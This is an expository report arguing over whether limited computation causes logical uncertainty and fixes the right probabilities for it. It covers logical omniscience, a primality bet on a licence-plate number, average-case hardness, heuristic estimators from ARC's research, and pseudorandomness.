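# Computational hardness as the source of an agent's logical uncertainty

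## What logical uncertainty is and how computation is said to cause it

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a fact that already follows from what one knows. Someone can know the definition of pi and a correct method for calculating its digits, but still not know whether the 87,653rd digit is odd or even because they haven't done the calculation. Standard probability theory does not allow for this kind of uncertainty, a problem that writers on probability have recognised since at least 1950. Computer scientists have since offered the explanation that reasoning takes time and memory, which people and machines have in limited amounts, so they do not know what they have not computed. This explanation sounds obvious for a digit of pi but less so for an unproved conjecture, and even for the digit it may not establish how unsure someone should be.

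*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) distinguishes logical from empirical uncertainty using the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An observer knows exactly which program the computer runs but is unsure what it will output. If the input depends on a coin toss the observer did not see, the uncertainty is empirical, and only a new observation of the world can remove it. If the program has no unknown input and simply computes the parity of the 87,653rd digit of pi, the uncertainty is logical, and the observer can remove it by calculating the answer, though reading the output wire would also work. Most practical cases involve both kinds. An engineer may not know how hard the wind will blow on a bridge, and may also not know what her own equations imply for a given wind.

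Information theory, Claude Shannon's mathematics of signals, does not easily account for the second kind of uncertainty. On Shannon's measure, running a fixed program on known data yields no new information about the data. Yet mathematicians call a worked special case "informative". *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) explains this by placing the uncertainty in a conjecture about the data rather than in the data themselves. The paper describes a mathematician's beliefs as degrees of confidence in statements linked by implication, so that proving a consequence of a conjecture raises confidence in the conjecture, and disproving one lowers it.

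### Logical omniscience

An agent's probabilities are coherent when they obey the laws of probability and logic, so that no combination of bets guarantees the agent a loss. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives three rules for coherent probabilities over sentences: a tautology has probability 1, equivalent sentences have equal probabilities, and the probability of A is the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A and not B". It follows that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. A is then equivalent to "A and B", and the probability of B is the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "B and not A".

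Now let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", and suppose that it is true. Garrabrant and colleagues need only three lines to make trouble:

1. φ is a theorem, and a theorem follows from anything, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies φ.
2. Therefore P(φ) ≥ P(1 + 1 = 2).
3. P(1 + 1 = 2) = 1, so P(φ) = 1.

"Implies" is used here in the logician's sense, in which any premise implies a true conclusion, whether or not the two are related. If the digit is not 7, the same argument applies to the negation of φ, and P(φ) is 0. A coherent agent who knows what pi is therefore cannot assign φ the 10% probability that nearly everyone would give it. It must be logically omniscient, meaning certain of every logical consequence of what it knows.

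Logical uncertainty makes the betting argument for coherence look odd. Suppose the digit is a 4, and an agent pays ten cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is a 7. The agent is bound to lose the ten cents, but only a bookmaker who has worked out the digit can know that. Garrabrant and colleagues base their own theory on this limitation, counting only the betting strategies that a fast algorithm can produce.

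The statistician Leonard Savage openly accepted omniscience. His *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) develops a theory of personal probability, in which a probability measures one person's confidence in a proposition. Savage lists things a person might be unsure about, including whether an egg is rotten, the temperature in Chicago, and the complete decimal expansion of pi. He called the last "a little anomalous", since a person could know it by logic alone. For example, a circle of radius 1 fits inside a square of side 2, so pi is less than 4, and refinements of this method give as many digits as anyone wants. In a footnote, he concluded that a logical person cannot be uncertain about decidable mathematics, and he doubted that anyone could build a truly formal theory of the probability of conjectures.

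In 1967 Savage raised a difficulty for his own theory. To comply with the theory, a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit, which is plainly bad advice if ten dollars are at stake and the machine time costs a thousand. In 1950 I. J. Good had already proposed a weaker form of coherence that a limited reasoner could meet. The philosopher Ian Hacking, replying to Savage, called the difficulty "entirely general" and proposed that an implication should constrain an agent's probabilities only once the agent has proved it. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, this leaves open which probabilities the agent should hold before the proof.

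An agent also cannot simply assign 50% to "odd" and reason as before. Bloom and Demski's *Logical Uncertainty* shows why with a bet on the googolth digit of pi (a googol is 10¹⁰⁰). Either "odd" or "even" is false; call the false one Q. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood like Q, including that the agent will win a billion dollars. If Q has probability one half, the bet should therefore be worth at least $500 million. An agent that assigns probability one half to a mathematical falsehood has to give up some of the inferences that ordinary logic allows.

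Models of ideal agents usually assume that the agent has no logical uncertainty. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a video game player, Alexei, who can hold the entire game in his mind. Alexei may not know which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows what every sequence of button presses would produce, so all his uncertainty is empirical. Like real agents, the paper's other character, Emmy, is part of the world she reasons about and smaller than it, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it.

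### Algorithms, proofs and scores

Kosoy's *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016) illustrates logical uncertainty with a bet. Two friends are walking in the city when a car passes with the number 7614829 on its plate. One offers ten to one that the number is composite (not prime). Neither can test this mentally, but the other can estimate the chance that the number is prime. By the prime number theorem, roughly one number in ln N is prime near a large number N, or about 6% here. The number is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 2, 3/2 and 5/4. Kosoy arrives at about 22% (nearer 24% without intermediate rounding). A ten-to-one bet breaks even at 9%, so the second friend accepts, but loses because 7614829 is 271 × 28099.

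An algorithm is a procedure explicit enough for a machine to follow. Trial division, for example, tests whether a number is prime by dividing it by every whole number from 2 up to its square root. A decision problem is a family of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this number prime?" asked about all whole numbers, and 7614829 is one instance of that problem. Computer scientists measure how an algorithm's running time grows with the length of the instance, here the number of digits. Trial division takes at most 2,758 divisions for the plate, but every two further digits multiply the work by ten, so a 200-digit number can take about 10¹⁰⁰ divisions. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time stays within a fixed power of the length, such as the cube of the number of digits. This is the usual formal stand-in for "fast". Trial division does not run in polynomial time, but mathematicians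 have had a polynomial-time method for testing primality since 2002. The problem is therefore easy in the formal sense, and the friend was unsure only because they had no pencil or phone.

Mathematicians settle many questions by proof from axioms rather than by a calculation of known length. Axioms are sentences taken as starting points, and Peano arithmetic is a standard set of them about the whole numbers. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule. A machine can check such a list, so it can also go through all possible lists, shortest first, and eventually find every theorem. This search eventually settles any decidable sentence, meaning one that the axioms prove or refute, but it never ends for an independent sentence, which they neither prove nor refute. Kosoy's example of an independent sentence is that no infinite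 size lies between the size of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers, which ZFC, the standard set of axioms for set theory, neither proves nor refutes. Doubt about this sentence is doubt about mathematics, but strictly it is not logical uncertainty, because neither answer follows from the axioms.

This report judges probabilities by their calibration and their Brier score. An agent is calibrated when its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the claims to which it gives 70% are true. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), averaged over cases, and lower is better. An agent can be calibrated while computing very little. For whole numbers about the size of the one on the plate, an agent that gives every number a 6.3% chance of being prime is calibrated and has a Brier score of about 0.059.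 An agent that first tries dividing by 2, 3 and 5, then says 0% if one of them divides the number and 24% if none does, is also calibrated and scores about 0.048. An agent that runs a full primality test scores 0. All three agents have the same information and differ only in how much they compute.

### The removal, cause and number claims

The idea that logical uncertainty comes from limited computation runs together three claims, and someone can accept one and reject another.

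The removal claim is that an agent with unlimited computation would have no uncertainty about mathematics. This is hard to dispute for the googolth digit of pi because, as Bloom and Demski point out, a finite amount of computing power would settle it. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, observes that if one allows arbitrary computations, "the problem immediately disappears", but he deliberately considers only decidable problems. Under Yuan's three rules, an agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of every theorem, but it may still be uncertain about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

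A 1982 framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir requires an ideal agent to be certain of every truth about the whole numbers, provable or not. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no formula of arithmetic can define probabilities that meet this requirement, so no computer program could produce them either. Such a formula could be used to define arithmetical truth, by picking out the sentences with probability 1, and a theorem of Alfred Tarski rules that out. So if the removal claim covers all truths of arithmetic, "unlimited computation" has to mean more than an ordinary computer with no time limit.

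The cause claim is that an actual agent is unsure of a mathematical fact because settling it takes more computation than the agent has done. Kosoy asserts this outright for cases like the number plate, writing that real-life uncertainty is "not only information-theoretic but also complexity-theoretic". MacFie supports it by saying that finding proofs is a matter of computation, so the ability to reason is equivalent to computing resources. The cause claim can hold for every decidable sentence even though the removal claim fails for an independent one.

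One can reasonably accept that unlimited computation would remove logical uncertainty and still doubt that limited computation causes it. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* says that the most important advances often come from new concepts rather than from more calculation within the old framework. A mathematician might be stuck for ten years on a conjecture that has a two-page proof. Unlimited blind search would find the proof, but it seems more natural to say that the mathematician lacks an idea than that the mathematician lacks computing time. A defender of the causal claim can answer that finding the idea is itself a search, which takes computation. That seems right, but it makes the claim very hard to refute, because any ignorance of a decidable fact then counts as computation not yet done.

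The number claim, the most ambitious, is that what an agent's computation can and cannot detect determines which probability it should assign. Suppose two agents have the same machine and the same computing budget, and neither can come close to computing the googolth digit of pi. One assigns a probability of 10% to the digit being 7, and the other assigns 60%. More computation would cure their uncertainty, and they are uncertain because the computation required exceeds their budget, but the size of the budget does not by itself favour either figure. Savage held that two reasonable people with the same evidence may have different degrees of confidence. Someone who extends that view to mathematics can accept the cause claim and deny the number claim.

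A 60% probability that a remote digit of pi is 7 looks wrong. One traditional reason, which doesn't involve computing, is the principle of insufficient reason: an agent with no reason to prefer any digit should treat them all alike. MacFie notes that, by the same principle, a person who knows only that a remote digit is odd will feel that 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are equally likely. Defenders of the number claim have a different reason. If no fast procedure can tell in advance where the 7s fall, and 7s make up a tenth of the remote digits, then an agent that always says 10% has a Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better), one that always says 60% scores 0.34, and no fast method does better than always saying 10%. Both conditions are assumptions. When Yuan wrote in 2016, nobody had proved even that the ten digits of pi occur equally often.

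The number plate shows how such a probability changes as the work proceeds. After trying 2, 3 and 5 without finding a divisor, the friend should put the probability that the number is prime at about 24%. It rises to about a third after the friend rules out 7, 11 and 13, and to more than 60% after every prime below 271. It then falls to zero, because 271 divides the number. Until that last division, more computing made the friend steadily more confident of something false. On the number claim, each figure was still correct for the work done up to that point, because among all numbers that none of the primes tried so far divides, about that share are prime.

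Kosoy turns this into a definition, in which the right probabilities come from a fast algorithm whose average squared error no other fast algorithm beats by more than a negligible amount. MacFie doubts that the resulting numbers are fully objective, partly because someone has to choose which family of questions to average over. The number 7614829 belongs both to the family of whole numbers of its size and to the family of numbers on which friends offer bets. If friends tend to offer bets they expect to win, the share of primes may be much lower in the second family.

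## Which kind of hardness matters, and whether a single question can have it

The friend who lost the bet on the number plate lacked only a pencil and a few minutes. When computer scientists call a problem hard, they mean something much stronger, and they are describing a whole type of question rather than one number. The idea that limited computation causes logical uncertainty therefore has several readings, and one that supports the cause claim may not support the number claim.

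### Budgets, worst cases and averages

In the weakest sense, a calculation is hard if a particular agent, with the methods it has, cannot finish it in the time available. Few people can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads in ten seconds, so most would still be unsure of the middle digits of the product, even though multiplication is one of the easiest problems in computer science.

A problem is hard in the worst case when every fast algorithm fails on at least some of its instances. One standard example is deciding whether a map of towns and roads allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Nobody knows a fast algorithm that is right about every map, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. But if someone draws a map of 100 towns by tossing a coin for each possible road, the map almost certainly has such a trip, so an agent that says "yes" without looking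 is almost never wrong. Even if the problem is hard in the worst case, the agent has very little to be uncertain about on maps drawn this way.

Worst-case hardness is also a poor guide to assigning probabilities. MacFie points out that if we judge an algorithm by its worst score on any instance, the best policy is to answer 50% every time, unless the algorithm can solve the problem exactly. Under the Brier score, answering 50% gives a penalty of 0.25 on every instance. An algorithm with a smaller worst-case penalty must be on the correct side of 50% every time, so rounding its answers to 0 or 1 would solve the problem. By this standard, someone who cannot finish testing the plate should call it 50% likely to be prime, although only about one in sixteen numbers of that size is prime.

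Average-case hardness takes into account how often each instance comes up. Kosoy adopts its basic object, the distributional decision problem, which is a pair (D, L). L is the set of inputs for which the answer is yes. D is a sequence of probability distributions D¹, D², …, where Dᵏ gives the probability of each input when the size parameter is k. For number plates, L could be the set of primes, and Dᵏ could draw a k-digit number uniformly at random. The problem is hard on average if every algorithm that runs in time polynomial in k gets a substantial share of the draws wrong.

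The choice of distribution can matter more than the question. Take "Does the smallest prime factor of N end in 3?" If N is a random large number, dividing by the 168 primes below 1,000 settles the matter about 92% of the time. If N is instead the product of two random 150-digit primes, those divisions achieve nothing, and no known fast method for an ordinary computer does better than answering 25% every time. (Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often. Nobody has proved that a better method does not exist.)

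The cause claim is that settling a fact takes more computation than the agent has spent, so it needs only the concrete budget. The number claim needs something like average-case hardness. The 25% is a good answer for products of two large primes because the answer is yes for a quarter of that population, and no known fast test can tell the yes cases from the no cases. Without that population, it is unclear what the 25% is a share of.

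### The number plate, division by division

An agent can be uncertain about a question that is not very hard, such as whether the plate number 7614829 is prime. Before any division, the prime number theorem gives the number a 6.3% chance of being prime. Finding that a prime p does not divide it raises that chance by a factor of p/(p − 1), because ruling out the multiples of p removes one in every p candidates but no primes except p itself.

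| Primes tried without success | Latest multiplier | Estimated chance that 7614829 is prime |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 6.3% |
| 2 | 2 | 12.6% |
| 2, 3 | 3/2 | 18.9% |
| 2, 3, 5 | 5/4 | 23.7% |
| up to 7 | 7/6 | 27.6% |
| up to 11 | 11/10 | 30.4% |
| up to 13 | 13/12 | 32.9% |
| all 25 primes below 100 | – | 52.5% |
| all 57 primes below 271 | – | 63.6% |

The 58th prime is 271, and it divides the number.

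Even complete trial division is a small job, since it needs only the 402 primes below the square root. Fermat's test is quicker. It uses the fact that if N is an odd prime, dividing 2 to the power N − 1 by N leaves remainder 1. For the plate, the test takes 22 squarings and a few doublings, and the remainder is not 1, so the number is composite. A few composite numbers pass Fermat's test, but the polynomial-time method of 2002 identifies them too. Primality testing is therefore easy even in the worst case. Anyone who claims that hardness in the theorist's sense causes all logical uncertainty cannot use this example as support.

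As the estimate in the table climbed misleadingly, the Brier penalty on this one number rose from 0.004 at the start to 0.40 after 57 divisions. The friend made no mistake. Of the numbers that have survived division by 2, 3 and 5, six in seven also survive division by 7, and the estimate that they are prime rises from 23.7% to 27.6%, while for the seventh it drops to zero. Six sevenths of 27.6 is 23.7, so before dividing, the friend could not expect the estimate to rise or fall on average. Over the whole population, the extra work lowers the average penalty. But a composite number whose smallest factor is 271 has to survive 57 divisions first, and each one raises the estimate that it is prime. The climb depends on the method as well as the number, because Fermat's test would have taken the estimate from 6.3% straight to zero.

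### The single-question objection

So far the probabilities for the plate have come from a population, but the bet was about one number. MacFie argues that one cannot meaningfully discuss the difficulty of a problem with only one input, "since obviously the best output is the actual truth value". Suppose one program only prints "prime" and another only prints "composite". One of them is right about 7614829, and it finishes almost at once. The same holds for any decidable sentence, including a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to settle for centuries. So no single question is hard if hardness means that no fast program gives the right answer.

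Embedding the question in a larger problem does not automatically help. The standard definitions describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so, as MacFie notes, no finite set of inputs affects them. If an excellent algorithm for assigning probabilities to primality questions were changed to assign 99% to 7614829 being prime, it would be just as good by the asymptotic standard.

The objection weakens the cause claim much less than the number claim. A program that prints "composite" doesn't help an agent that has no reason to prefer it to one that prints "prime", since choosing between them means answering the original question. The cause claim depends on how much computation the agent needs to settle the question by the methods it actually has, and that amount is definite even for a single number. The friend needed 58 divisions. Under the number claim, though, the right probability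 is the best one available within the budget, which means considering every program that fits the budget. One of these is the program that prints the truth, and its probability is always 0 or 1.

### Choosing a family of questions

The usual reply is to grade a method over a family of questions rather than grade a single answer. There are nine million seven-digit numbers. If all are equally likely, building in the right answer for one of them improves the average Brier score by at most one nine-millionth. A limit on program length would stop anyone from building in all nine million answers.

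Choosing which family to use is what philosophers of probability call the reference-class problem. For example, a patient may belong to several groups with different death rates. Part of the problem has a good answer here. An agent with enough compute to divide by 2, 3 and 5 should judge the number on the plate by the numbers of its size that aren't divisible by any of them, rather than by all numbers of its size, because the narrower family gives better scores on average. In general, the agent should narrow the family as far as its computing budget allows, which is close to the number claim.

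That leaves the outermost family, the population from which the questions came. The question about the plate came from a real process, in which an office issued the plates and a friend chose when to offer a bet. The agent is empirically uncertain about how that process works and can learn about it by watching. The same goes for exam questions or the bugs in a company's code. A lone conjecture has no such process behind it. MacFie discusses Kurt Gödel's example of the conjecture that, for every n, the digits of pi between the n-th and the n²-th include at least one that is not 0. Gödel thought that the probability of this statement approaches 1 as one checks larger and larger n. The logician George Boolos asked how anyone would compute such a probability, and for which n it would pass 0.999. One could average over all sentences of the same length, all conjectures about pi, or all conjectures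 that mathematicians have found worth stating, and nothing in the conjecture itself gives a reason to choose one of these populations over the others.

MacFie suggests assessing general methods rather than individual values, because people use their heuristics consistently across problems. This is sensible, and it is how we would assess a weather forecaster. But it changes the number claim from a claim about the right probability for Gödel's sentence to one about a good policy for sentences of some kind, and two equally good policies could assign Gödel's sentence different probabilities.

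### Measuring one question by program length

In 1986 the complexity theorists Ker-I Ko, Pekka Orponen, Uwe Schöning and Osamu Watanabe proposed instance complexity, a measure of how hard an individual question is. It is defined relative to a type of question and a time limit. A question's instance complexity is the length of the shortest program that answers it correctly within the limit and that, on every other question of the type, either answers correctly within the limit or abstains.

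The clause about other questions rules out the cheating program "print 'composite'", which is wrong about every prime. It allows a program that prints "composite" if the number is larger than 271 and divisible by 271, and otherwise abstains. This program has to store 271, which takes 9 binary digits, whereas the plate itself takes 23. The fallback is to store the whole question with its answer and abstain on everything else. A question is hard as an individual when no allowed program is much shorter than this fallback. The fallback's length depends on the question's time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the question within a time limit. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a typical random string has complexity close to its own length.

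By this measure, no primality question is hard under a generous polynomial time limit, because one fixed program, the fast primality test, answers them all. This matches the earlier conclusion about the plate.

Instance complexity partly answers the single-question objection. It needs no distribution, but it still needs a type of question, and if the type is "Is this multiple of 271 prime?", a trivial program settles the plate. Its values also depend on the programming language, up to a constant, and for a 23-digit binary number that constant can easily be larger than everything else. MacFie mentions a similar freedom in Solomonoff's prior, which assigns probabilities to strings according to the programs that print them. A suitable choice of machine gives any one string almost any probability. Most importantly for the number claim, instance complexity might show that a sentence is hard to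 settle, but it offers no way of getting from that to a probability of 10% or 60%.

Applying Kolmogorov complexity to the answer instead of the question does not give a useful measure of a single question's hardness, because the answer to a yes-or-no question is one bit, which a very short program can print. The measure becomes informative only for long strings of answers, which belong to a family of questions rather than a single one.

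### Estimating from arguments

Mathematicians attach rough probabilities to single conjectures, usually by looking at the structure of the statement, assuming that parts with no visible connection are unrelated, and calculating. They rarely rely on the share of similar conjectures that turned out true. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask whether a machine could do this by fixed rules. They define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. The estimator does not have to find the arguments itself. It is modelled on a proof checker, but a proof checker gives no verdict on a statement until it receives a valid proof, while a heuristic estimator always gives a number and revises it as it receives more arguments.

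They want such an estimator to meet six conditions:

- It estimates a constant as that constant.
- It is linear: its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
- It respects proofs. Anyone with a proof that X is at least 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- Irrelevant arguments do not change the estimate.
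- Neither does repeating or reordering the arguments.
- Unless some argument connects X and Y, the estimate of X times Y is the product of the two estimates. This is the presumption of independence.

The conditions on irrelevant arguments and on independence are informal, because nobody has a satisfactory definition of "irrelevant" or "connected". In 2022 Christiano and his co-authors knew of no estimator that met all six conditions.

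*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the intended behaviour with the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each of the twenty digits could be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so the estimate of the sum is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 returns it to 90. After twenty proofs the estimate is 78, which is exact. The sum is a single quantity, and its estimate at each stage depends only on which digits have been worked out.

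The same reasoning answers Boolos. One digit lies strictly between the second and fourth digits of pi, five lie between the third and the ninth, and eleven between the fourth and the sixteenth. If each digit is 0 with probability 1/10, independently of the others, Gödel's statement fails at n = 2 with probability 1/10, at n = 3 with probability 1/100,000, and at n = 4 with probability 1/100,000,000,000. Before any checking, the probability that the statement holds for every n from 2 up is about 0.9. Finding that the third digit is not 0 raises it to about 0.99999, so the first check is enough to take it past 0.999.

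Checking cases raises the probability here only because fewer cases remain. Unlike a pollster's sample, the checked cases are not evidence of how the rest will turn out. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where this line of work began, illustrates the difference in a 2026 post, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Suppose each whole number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) is given the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and we want to estimate the average value. If the values of a thousand randomly chosen numbers add up to 40, a pollster would estimate the average at 0.04. An estimator that presumes independence would treat the unchecked values as averaging zero, so its estimate would be 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The second estimate is much better here, because mathematicians have proved that the two values occur equally often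 in the long run. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed, would also imply that the values cancel about as thoroughly as coin tosses do.

### How the estimates go wrong

Fermat's last theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. It is a good test because the answer is known and the heuristic is easy to follow. When n = 4 and b is no larger than a, there are a numbers of the form a⁴ + b⁴ between a⁴ and 2a⁴, and about 0.19a fourth powers. If the two sets are unrelated, the expected number of coincidences is a × 0.19a ÷ a⁴, or 0.19/a². Christiano and colleagues add this up over all a, rounding the count of fourth powers down to a whole number each time, and get a 2.8% chance that a solution exists.

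Further arguments move the estimate both down and up. The case a = 6 contributed about half a percentage point, but the only candidate for c is 7, and 7⁴ − 6⁴ = 1,105 is not a fourth power, so the estimate falls to 2.3%. Any solution whose terms share a factor can be reduced to a smaller solution, so counting only solutions without a shared factor lowers the estimate to 1.4%. Both kinds of number are more common near the bottom of the range, which raises it to 1.7%. Fourth powers leave a remainder of only 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which raises it to 2.2%. Checking a modest number of further cases makes it about 99.99% likely that there are no solutions.

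For n = 3 the same method fails completely. The expected number of coincidences shrinks only like 1/a, so the sum grows without limit and the estimated probability that a solution exists is 1, when in fact there is none. The heuristic predicts about three solutions up to a million, but a search of that range finds none, which had a 5% chance of happening under the heuristic. The heuristic overlooks a formula that turns any solution into a larger one. Careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0.

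The case of n = 3 exposes a limit on what these numbers mean. Christiano and his co-authors note that the estimate includes uncertainty from chance but leaves out the possibility that somebody will notice a connection nobody had thought of. In their simpler example, the prime number theorem and the presumption of independence give probability 1 that infinitely many pairs of numbers x and x + 2 are both prime. The same reasoning gives probability 1 for x and x + 1, which is absurd because one of the two is always even. The 2022 paper states that such estimates need not be calibrated. An agent that bet its savings whenever a heuristic gave probability 1 would eventually lose them. The agent also needs to know how often similar arguments have failed before, which is a share within a family of arguments.

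Still, such heuristics have a good record. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that no fourth power is the sum of three others. The heuristic predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread, and in 1988 Noam Elkies showed that Euler was wrong. The smallest counterexample involves fourth powers of numbers with up to six digits, so someone who had checked only small cases would have agreed with Euler. Christiano, Neyman and Xu looked at a random sample from a list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory and guessed that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three quarters of them, though they warn against taking the figure too seriously.

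The number plate example fits the same pattern, since multiplying by p/(p − 1) for each prime treats divisibility by different primes as independent. This is nearly right for primes up to 271. But if someone tried all 402 primes up to the square root of a number this size and found no divisor, the number would certainly be prime, while the multiplications would give a probability of only 89%. The finished search is a proof, so a heuristic estimator that respects proofs must assign 100%.

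The arguments only partly answer the single-question objection. They replace the family of questions and have the advantage that they can be inspected, but they still depend on families. The estimate for Fermat's equation treated fourth powers as if they were scattered evenly between a⁴ and 2a⁴, and the later corrections amount to choosing a better population for them. The problem of hard-coding also returns. The 2022 paper acknowledges that an estimator could pass any finite list of test cases by having the expected answers built in, so it proposes judging estimators on examples held back from their designers or requiring the estimator to be simple.

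### What fast estimators can and cannot achieve

Later work shows that the conditions are hard to meet together. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, studies circuits, which are fixed networks of logic gates that turn a string of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. The goal is to estimate the share of inputs on which a circuit outputs 1. Assuming that all gates are independent gives a quick but often bad estimate. For one small circuit in the 2022 paper, it gives 30/64 when the truth is 2/8, because two of the gates share an input. Neyman constructs a fast estimator that is linear and respects proofs. It collects every linear relation that the arguments prove and finds a set of numbers that satisfies them all.

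Its estimates are partly arbitrary, however, and they can fall below 0 or above 1. Neyman proves that no fast estimator can be linear, respect proofs and always stay between 0 and 1 unless P = PP, which would make it easy to count the solutions of enormous puzzles and which hardly anyone believes. The proof uses formulas made of k clauses, where each clause fails for one of the eight possible settings of its three variables. The input includes the values of the variables and the choice of which setting fails in each clause. There is a short proof that the share of all such inputs satisfying every clause is exactly (7/8)ᵏ, and another that the share is 0 among inputs where a given clause fails. If the estimates always stay between 0 and 1, then wherever a clause fails they must all be 0, because they average to 0 and none is negative. Every remaining estimate must then be exactly 1 for the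 overall average to reach (7/8)ᵏ. The estimator is therefore right about every input, and by linearity it gives an exact count of the solutions of any formula of this kind.

Forcing estimates into a sensible range by other means can let irrelevant arguments change them. Suppose an estimator knows nothing about three circuits and puts each at 1/2, the centre of the possible values. It then learns the relations that always hold between these circuits and a fourth circuit that outputs 1 exactly when all three do. If it moves to the centre of the new set of possibilities, its estimate for each of the three becomes 14/25, even though the relations hold whatever the three circuits are.

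The 2024 paper on iterated expectations tries a further condition, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Before the proof about √101 arrives, the estimator's prediction of its next estimate should equal its current one, 90, just as the friend's 23.7% was the average of the estimates that the division by 7 could lead to. An estimator could meet this condition by treating questions about itself as a special case, so the condition is a weak guide to finding a good estimator. Christiano and colleagues therefore also tried an objective version, which returns to the family approach by requiring errors to average out over a stated distribution of questions. For one natural type of quantity, finding the weighted combination of two estimates that passes this test is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. For another type,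 the combination that passes gives negative estimates for quantities that must be positive. The paper concludes that the objective approach is unlikely to succeed.

Estimators of this kind now work very well where the family is simple and known. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a plain layered neural network with random weights over random inputs, without running any inputs through it. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and works out, layer by layer, the means of the activations, how they vary together, and their more complicated departures from a bell curve, up to a chosen order. For a network n units wide and of fixed depth, they prove that the method can reach a given small error about n times faster than sampling. In experiments on networks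 256 units wide with four hidden layers, it beat sampling over compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

The method receives the weights of one particular network, so in a sense it answers a single question. But its guarantee is an average over random choices of the weights, and a trained network's weights are not random. In its post, ARC suggests using short programs to describe an unusual object, such as a trained network, as a typical member of some other distribution. If that worked, it would address the reference-class problem by giving a principled way to get from one question to the family it belongs to. ARC also says that it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example.

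## How a determined answer can look random to a limited observer

A 10% estimate that a remote digit of pi is 7 is a good forecast only if no feasible procedure can pick out the 7s in advance. Cryptographers defined such conditions precisely in the early 1980s because the security of ciphers depends on them. An intercepted message and the public details of the cipher often determine the original text completely, so an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could find it by trying every key. The cipher protects the text only if the message looks like noise to anyone with realistic computing power.

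### Tests, generators and the next bit

A distinguisher, or statistical test, is a fast algorithm that receives a string of 0s and 1s from one of two sources and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 on strings from one source and on strings from the other. Suppose one source produces strings of 100 fair coin tosses, and the other uses a biased coin that gives a 1 60% of the time. A distinguisher that outputs 1 when a string has more than fifty 1s will do so on about 46% of the fair strings and 97% of the biased ones, so its advantage is about 0.51.

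Two sources of strings are computationally indistinguishable when every fast algorithm for telling them apart has a negligible advantage, meaning an advantage that shrinks faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the strings' length. A source is pseudorandom when it is computationally indistinguishable from fair coin tosses. The cryptographer Goldwasser, in *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography*, notes that the definition makes no sense for a single string, because either source could have produced it. Like average-case hardness, pseudorandomness is a property of a distribution.

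A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that uses a fixed rule to stretch a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that looks random to a fast observer. Suppose it turns 128 bits into 1,000. It can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so an observer who could try every seed would almost always be able to tell its output from a random string. After reading the first 200 bits, that observer could usually work out the seed and compute the remaining 800. A fast observer who knows the program and has read the same 200 bits has the same information but can predict bit 201 no better than by tossing a coin, so its uncertainty about that bit is logical uncertainty.

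Next-bit unpredictability means that no fast algorithm can read the start of the output and guess the following bit with probability more than negligibly above one half. In 1982 Andrew Yao showed that a generator has this property exactly when its output is pseudorandom. Pseudorandomness implies unpredictability because a distinguisher can run any successful predictor and output 1 whenever the guess is right. A predictor that is right 51% of the time on the generator's output would be right only 50% of the time on fair coin flips.

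The other direction is more surprising, since a test might detect a global pattern that seems unrelated to any particular bit. Suppose a distinguisher outputs 1 on 60% of the generator's 1,000-bit strings and on 50% of truly random ones. We can build mixed strings whose first i bits come from the generator and the rest from coin tosses. As i goes from 0 to 1,000, the distinguisher's rate rises from 50% to 60%, so at least one of the 1,000 steps adds 0.01 percentage points or more. To exploit that step, a predictor reads the first i bits, guesses the next one at random, fills in the rest with coin tosses and runs the distinguisher. It keeps the guess if the output is 1 and reverses it if the output is 0. Its success rate is 50% plus the size of the step, or at least 50.01%. This edge is tiny, but with the 10-point gap held fixed, it shrinks only in inverse proportion to the string's length,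 which is too slow to count as negligible.

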